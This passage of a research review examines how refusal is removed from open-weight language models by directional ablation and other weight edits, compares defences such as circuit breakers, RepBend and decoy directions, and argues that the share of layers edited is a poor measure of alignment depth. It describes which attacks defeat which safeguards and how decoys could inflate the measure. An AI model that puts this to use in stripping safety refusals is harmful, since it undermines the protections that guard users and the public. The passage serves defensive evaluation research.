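Muhamed and colleagues also tested several rival defences on Llama 3 8B. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations to provoke harmful answers and trains the model to resist. RepBend uses training to reshape how the model represents harmful and harmless text. The table compares harmful answers after ordinary directional ablation with those after the automated tool's best weight edit. The last column shows how many harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the unedited models answered.

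| Defence | Harmful answers, ordinary ablation | Harmful answers, automated weight edit | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.8% | 82.3% | 20.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| Decoy directions | 1.8% | 18.0% | 91.6% |

All five defences look strong against ordinary ablation, with rates between 1% and 7%, but against the automated tool the rates range from 1% to 85%. ReFAT gave almost no protection against the tool, although it had trained the model specifically for the loss of its refusal direction. Resistance to one edit is evidently a poor guide to resistance to another, even when both edits remove directions.

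For the ReFAT result, Muhamed and colleagues used a publicly released version of the model, which may not match the one in the original paper. It answered only 60.4% of the harmless questions, whereas Yu and colleagues reported 97.6% for theirs.

RepBend did much better than the others, and Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training by gradient descent can tie refusal to many parameters. This may be true of RepBend, but such training doesn't always have this effect, because ReFAT and latent adversarial training also use gradient descent and both failed. When the attacker kept re-estimating the direction, even the model trained with RepBend gave harmful answers 58% of the time, and the one trained with circuit breakers did so 75% of the time.

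All the attacks in this comparison estimate a direction at some point. Edits such as ARA adjust the weights without estimating one, so they could get past a decoy entirely. Young recommends testing direction-based defences against such edits.

Protection against jailbreak prompts has had more outside testing. Coalson and Hong tried six jailbreak methods on five DeepRefusal models, which they had either trained themselves or obtained. The attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time on average, compared with about 28% for the undefended models and 1.6% for models with Coalson and Hong's own defense. This confirms that training under ablation helps against jailbreaks, though part of the effect comes from refusing more in general. The DeepRefusal models answered an average of 60% of 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 92% for the undefended models.

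Decoys gave more uneven protection. An attack that optimises a string of characters succeeded 27.7% of the time against the original Llama model and 1.7% against the protected one. An attack that rephrases requests in ordinary language still succeeded 37.5% of the time, down from 55.1%. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that rephrasing works through the meaning of a request, which a defence against changes to activations doesn't address.

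Most of these outside tests come from teams promoting their own defence. The results may still be right, but such teams have little reason to tune a rival method as carefully as their own. None of these tests covered extended refusals, so the only evidence for them comes from the original paper, which tested one kind of edit on three small models.

### Defences against fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training aims to make safeguards survive further training on harmful data. Young, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that defences designed for fine-tuning gave limited protection against weight edits, even though both fine-tuning and editing change the weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best of 96 attempts at editing a single layer succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against these defences, compared with 99% when the model had no defence.

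Refusal in these models is about as shallow as it could be when measured by the share of layers edited, since changing one layer of 32 was enough to remove it. Yet their developers had trained them to be durable against fine-tuning. Refusal can be both shallow and durable in these senses because fine-tuning defences prepare a model for the changes that gradient descent tends to make, and a direct edit can change the weights in ways that training wouldn't.

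There is little evidence about the reverse case, in which a model that resists edits is fine-tuned. Xie and colleagues excluded fine-tuning from their work, as did Muhamed and colleagues. Resistance to edits may not protect against it, since training on harmful data could still undo refusals in the model that Qi and colleagues trained for greater token depth. Hiding a direction probably helps even less, because fine-tuning doesn't require locating refusal in the model.

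Whether a safeguard appears durable also depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Young cites work by Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) in which small changes to an attack's configuration could reverse the conclusion that a safeguard was durable. A safeguard that withstands one set of fine-tuning runs may therefore fail against a slightly different set.

### Withholding the capability

Unlike all these defences, filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data changes what a model knows and leaves its refusals alone. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, removing its refusal can't give it that knowledge. Filtering could therefore make an open-weight model safer even if its alignment were shallow in every sense.

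Experiments on edited models support the premise that a model's lack of ability limits the harm it can do. Young cites a study by Carleo and colleagues (2026), who removed refusal from code models and asked them to insert vulnerabilities into software. The models complied, but their size limited how often they succeeded. Likewise, when the small models in David and Gervais's *Ablating Safety* lost many of their refusals, their security scores hardly rose. Neither result shows that filtering would hold back a larger model, because small size limited these models.

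Filtering alone doesn't seem to make refusal durable. Agnihotri and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered and rewritten text still lost many of its refusals after an edit. They counted refusals but didn't measure how much dangerous information the answers contained, so their results don't show whether filtering reduced the danger. A better test would compare filtered and unfiltered models on dangerous tasks, first after removing refusal and then after further training on the material that was filtered out.

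The second part of that test matters because anyone with the weights can try to teach the model what its developer left out, or include it in a prompt. Filtering should therefore work best for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. It is harder to apply to cybersecurity, where the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps with what is needed to write and defend it.

A defence by Russinovich (2026) also aims to reduce what a user gains by removing refusal. As Young describes it, the defence is designed on the assumption that people will remove a model's refusals, and it makes most of the resulting answers to hazardous requests false. Such a model would look unprotected if it were judged only by how often it refuses.

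## Does the share of layers edited measure how deeply alignment is embedded?

A model that refuses until someone has edited most of its layers seems more deeply aligned than one that stops after an edit to a few. The reasoning behind this impression has three premises:

1. Editing a layer removes what that layer contributes to refusal, and little else.
2. The share of layers that an edit must change to end refusal is therefore the share that refusal depends on.
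3. The more layers refusal depends on, the more deeply alignment is embedded, and the harder it is to remove by any method.

If all three are true, the models that need the largest edits have the deepest alignment. Hadetskyi and colleagues accept part of this reasoning when they conclude that refusal is spread widely in very large models, but they don't treat resistance to their edit as proof of good safety training.

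Several points support the argument. The experiments change a model's weights and then count its refusals, so they test what refusal depends on, which measuring activations alone can't do. The edits hardly changed MMLU scores, so they probably didn't end refusal merely by damaging the model's general abilities. Backup components also make a system harder to disable. The argument is strongest if the share is based on the smallest set of layers whose editing ends refusal, found by trying every possible set with an accurate refusal direction. Finding that set is impractical in a real model but easy in a small invented one, and the invented model shows that even this share would not measure depth.

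### An invented ten-layer model

Suppose that a model's ten layers write these amounts of a refusal signal to the residual stream:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The layers write 16 units in total, and the model refuses if at least 8 remain. Editing a layer removes the units it writes. Editing layers 4 and 5 leaves 7 units, so the model stops refusing. Editing only one layer is never enough, so the smallest share of layers that ends refusal is two of ten, or 20%.

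If each layer instead writes 1.6 units, the total is still 16, but an edit has to reach six layers, or 60%, before fewer than 8 units remain. The argument works as intended here, because a more widely spread signal requires editing a larger share of the layers.

But the share can also rise when the spread of the signal stays the same. Suppose the model has the original, concentrated signal but now refuses if at least 2 units remain. Editing the three strongest layers leaves 3 units and editing a fourth leaves 2, so an edit has to change five layers, or 50%, to stop the refusal. The signal is no more widely spread, but the model has a larger safety margin, meaning it can lose more of the signal before it stops refusing. A developer might want a large margin, although a model that refuses at such a weak signal would probably also refuse more harmless requests.

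Differences in margin can even reverse a ranking. If the model with the even signal refused only at 12 units or more, editing three of its ten layers would stop it from refusing. Its share would be 30%, less than the 50% for the concentrated model that refuses at 2 units, even though all ten layers of the even model contribute equally to refusal.

These figures all assume that someone edits the most effective layers. Editing layers 1, 4, 7 and 10 of the original model removes only 5 units and leaves 11, so the model still refuses with 40% of its layers edited. It would still refuse even if someone edited every layer except 4 and 5, because those two write 9 units. Depending on which layers are edited, then, editing 20% of them can be enough to stop the model from refusing, or editing 80% can fail to.

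The next table shows what percentage of all possible sets of layers would end refusal if someone edited them.

| Layers edited | Concentrated signal, refuses at 8 | Even signal, refuses at 8 | Concentrated signal, refuses at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 48% | 0% | 1% |
| 6 | 66% | 100% | 6% |
| 8 | 93% | 100% | 40% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 70% |

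The choice of layers to edit makes a large difference if the signal is concentrated, but none if it is even, in which case refusal ends abruptly at six layers. Comparing many sets of the same size would therefore be better evidence of how the signal is spread than the smallest share of layers that ends refusal. In some of the models that Hadetskyi and colleagues tested, changing the rule for choosing layers changed the fall in refusal by about 70 percentage points. A gap that large rules out a signal that is perfectly even and additive, but it could come from uneven contributions or from interactions between layers.

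The example leaves out such interactions. In a real model, each layer computes its output from what earlier layers wrote, so editing one layer can change what later ones write. If layer 6 wrote its 4 units only in response to the signal from layer 5, editing layer 5 alone would remove 9 units, and refusal would end with 10% of the layers edited. Self-repair could increase the number of layers that need editing. If later layers added 2 units whenever the signal was low, editing layers 4 and 5 would leave 9 units, and ending refusal would require editing a third layer. Interactions can be large in practice, as they were between the groups of weights in GLM-5.3-Flash.

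The example also assumes that every harmful request produces the same signal. If a milder request produced half as much at each layer, the total would be exactly 8, and editing any one contributing layer would end refusal. The share of layers that must be edited therefore depends on the test requests as well as on the model.

### What successful and failed edits can show

A successful edit puts an upper bound on how many layers someone has to change, but a failed edit doesn't provide a lower bound, because it shows only that one combination of method, direction and layers didn't work. In the original ten-layer model, only 2 of the 45 possible pairs of layers end refusal when edited. Someone who tested 20 pairs at random would have a 30% chance of missing both and might conclude that editing two layers is never enough.

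Edits to real models also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with how many layers carry refusal. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* gives several examples from GLM-5.3-Flash:

- When the researchers left too many dimensions out of their estimate of the refusal direction, the result was still close to their usual direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. But ablating it left a refusal rate of 69%, compared with 16% for the usual direction.
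- Software that finds weight matrices by name would miss the experts and lower the refusal rate by less than 7 points.
- The model stores most of its weights in a low-precision format, and rounding the edited weights to fit that format restored part of what the edit had removed. One saved version refused 19% of prompts, although the same edit without rounding left only 3%. A more careful procedure brought the saved version down to 9%.

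Even many failed edits can give a misleading picture of how deeply alignment is embedded. Young searched for an edit that would remove refusal from Gemma 4, using one direction-based method. Every setting that stayed within thirty times the study's limit on changes to harmless answers left at least 98 refusals in 100 test prompts. Yet ARA removed nearly all of this model's refusals. ARA can fail too. In two searches on Qwen3.8, Young's best ARA edits left 59 and 63 refusals in 100 prompts, but the publisher of another ARA edit of that model, made with the same default settings, reports no refusals.

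The same problem arises with Kimi K2, one of the 24 models. Hadetskyi and colleagues' selective edit lowered its refusal rate by about 23 points, but they note that publicly available "uncensored" versions refuse at most 20% of requests in any category. The selective edit was meant to preserve most refusals, so its smaller effect can't show how much refusal a different edit would leave.

Upper bounds can also be wrong, because an edit that seems to remove refusal may only have been scored incorrectly. Lee and colleagues, who tested whether freezing layers protects refusal, compared phrase matching with a safety classifier on 91,090 replies and found that the two disagreed on 9,653. In 92% of the disagreements, the reply contained no stock refusal phrase but the classifier rated it safe. Phrase matching counts such replies as non-refusals, so it could make a small edit look sufficient when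 it isn't.

Even a correct upper bound counts the layers that need to change, not the layers that produce refusal. Some edits go beyond ablation by making a layer write against the refusal direction. In the ten-layer model, making layer 10 write −9 units would leave 7 and end refusal, although layer 10 had contributed nothing to it. If such edits counted, the smallest share would be 10% in every version of the example. Similarly, in four of six real models, Lee and colleagues removed nearly all explicit refusals by training only the last layer. The edited share can therefore indicate where refusal comes from only if the edit does no more than remove what each layer already writes.

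### What a valid measure would need

Ulurmak and Kurban treat safety scores as proxies, which can improve while the property they stand for does not. They recommend testing a proxy against an independent outcome it should track, and stating which conditions stay fixed. They also conclude that studies of models' internal mechanisms are too model-specific to justify a general distinction between "deep" and "shallow" alignment. The share of layers edited would support such a distinction only if it were stable, predicted how models respond to other kinds of change, and separated deeply embedded refusal from refusal that is merely hidden.

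A measure is stable if most of its variation comes from real differences between models:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_{\text{models}}}{V_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{models}}$ is the variance due to differences between models, and $V_{\text{total}}$ also includes variance due to the method, the choice of layers, the scoring and chance. The available studies aren't enough to calculate this for the edited share, but the method would probably account for much of the total variance. When Young repeated the searches on two small Qwen models, the choice of method explained 94% of the variation in remaining refusal in one model and 88% in the other.

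A single method can rank most models sensibly and still be badly wrong about one of them. Of the eight larger models in Young's study, Gemma 4 kept the most refusal after one direction-based method and the least after ARA. The Spearman correlation between the two methods' rankings of all eight models is only 0.26, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Without Gemma 4, the correlation is 0.89, and the two Mistral models come last in both rankings, though they also refused least before any edit.

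These rankings are based on how much refusal remains after an edit, not on the share of layers edited, but anything that changes the remaining refusal can also change the share. The share is not a stable measure, because the choice of layers alone has a 70-point effect.

If the share of layers edited measures how deeply alignment is embedded, it should also predict how well refusal survives other kinds of change, such as fine-tuning. The evidence is too thin to show whether it does, because the 24 models in the editing experiment and the six that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned have only Llama 3.1 8B in common. Some models trained to resist fine-tuning lost most of their refusals after an edit to a single layer, so a small share doesn't rule out resistance to fine-tuning. Other measures based on removing directions have the same limitation. Nakamura says that a low effective rank leaves a model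 vulnerable to the removal of a few directions but doesn't indicate how well it resists fine-tuning or jailbreaks. In Nakamura's small networks, effective rank didn't reliably predict resistance to removing directions either, since networks of equal rank differed greatly in that resistance.

A fair test would measure the share of layers edited to remove refusal in several models, then fine-tune each one on increasing amounts of harmful data. If the share measures depth, models with larger shares should need more harmful data before they stop refusing. The test would need more than three models, because two unrelated rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, compared with one time in 720 for six models. It would also have to account for model size and for how often each model refused at the start, because either could affect both the share and the amount of data needed.

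Researchers could also test the edited share on models built to have a known depth. Nakamura checked effective rank this way by making a small network follow a safety rule through three procedures. Effective rank was lowest when the change used a single direction, higher after ordinary fine-tuning, and highest after training that deliberately spread the change. Researchers could similarly train refusal into two, five or ten layers of otherwise identical models and see whether the edited share recovers those numbers.

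### Embedded or only hidden?

Decoy directions, such as those of Muhamed and colleagues, can increase the share of layers that must be edited to remove refusal just by hiding the model's refusal direction. Someone with the original model could check for this by finding the refusal direction there and removing it from the protected version, as Xie and colleagues did for other defences. If editing a small share of layers this way ends refusal, the larger share was needed only because the direction was hidden.

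Muhamed and colleagues examine how refusal is arranged before they add decoys, so the decoys don't affect the result. They call refusal localised if ablating any single layer in the region that controls it removes nearly all refusals, and distributed if ablating one layer has only a partial effect because many layers can compensate for one another. This doesn't fully solve the problem of measuring how widely refusal is spread. The original ten-layer model would not count as localised because ablating any one layer doesn't end its refusal, although ablating two together does.

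The edited share can also make refusal look shallower than it is. Ablation removes what a layer writes along a direction, but not the processing that produced it. Nakamura points out that a computation spread across a network can still write its result along only a few directions. For example, a model might use 20 layers to classify a request as harmful and two later layers to pass on the result. Editing those two would end refusal, so the share would be small even though the classification depended on much of the model.

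Concealment would become a larger problem if customers or regulators began to reward a high share of edited layers. A developer could add decoys in minutes, and these could raise the measured share without changing how the model refuses. Spreading refusal over more layers, which the share is supposed to measure, would take much more work because it would require retraining.

### Comparing models under one protocol

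Researchers could still use the share of layers edited to compare models, without claiming that it measures depth. If they edit every model in the same way, as Hadetskyi and colleagues did, differences in method can't explain differences in the results. Ulurmak and Kurban likewise call for common protocols that test fixed versions of models.

A common protocol helps, but it can suit one model better than another. Suppose the concentrated and even ten-layer models both refuse if at least 10 units remain. With the best choice of layers, removing refusal takes edits to two layers in the concentrated model and four in the even model. If researchers instead edit layers 1, 4, 7 and 10 of both, the concentrated model keeps 11 units and still refuses. The even model keeps 9.6 and complies, so the fixed protocol ranks the two models in the wrong order.

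The comparison is most trustworthy between versions of one model that differ only in their safety training, such as the copies of OLMo 2 that Labunets trained on differently worded refusals. These versions have the same architecture and number of layers, so the same edit is more likely to work equally well on each. Training can still move the refusal signal to other layers, so researchers should estimate the direction separately for each version and try several sets of layers. Comparisons between model families are much less trustworthy, for example because normalisation makes the same weight edit less complete in the Gemma and OLMo models in Young's study.

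The difference between two models must also be larger than chance would produce. In Young's study, that threshold is about 26 points for single searches, and it would fall to 13 if researchers averaged four searches per model. Young recommends at least two searches for each method, at least one direction-based and one optimisation-based method, prompts from several sources, two or more automatic judges, and more than one limit on how far an edit may change the model. People should also check a sample of the replies on which the judges disagree. A sample of 100 would let them estimate an error rate near 10% to within about six points.

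Under these conditions, the edited share can show how many layers a particular kind of edit must change before a model stops refusing. This could help a developer decide whether to release a model's weights. A small share is a clear warning, because anyone who downloads the model could make the same edit. Since someone may find a better edit after the release, a large share is weaker evidence that the model is safe to release than a small share is that it isn't.
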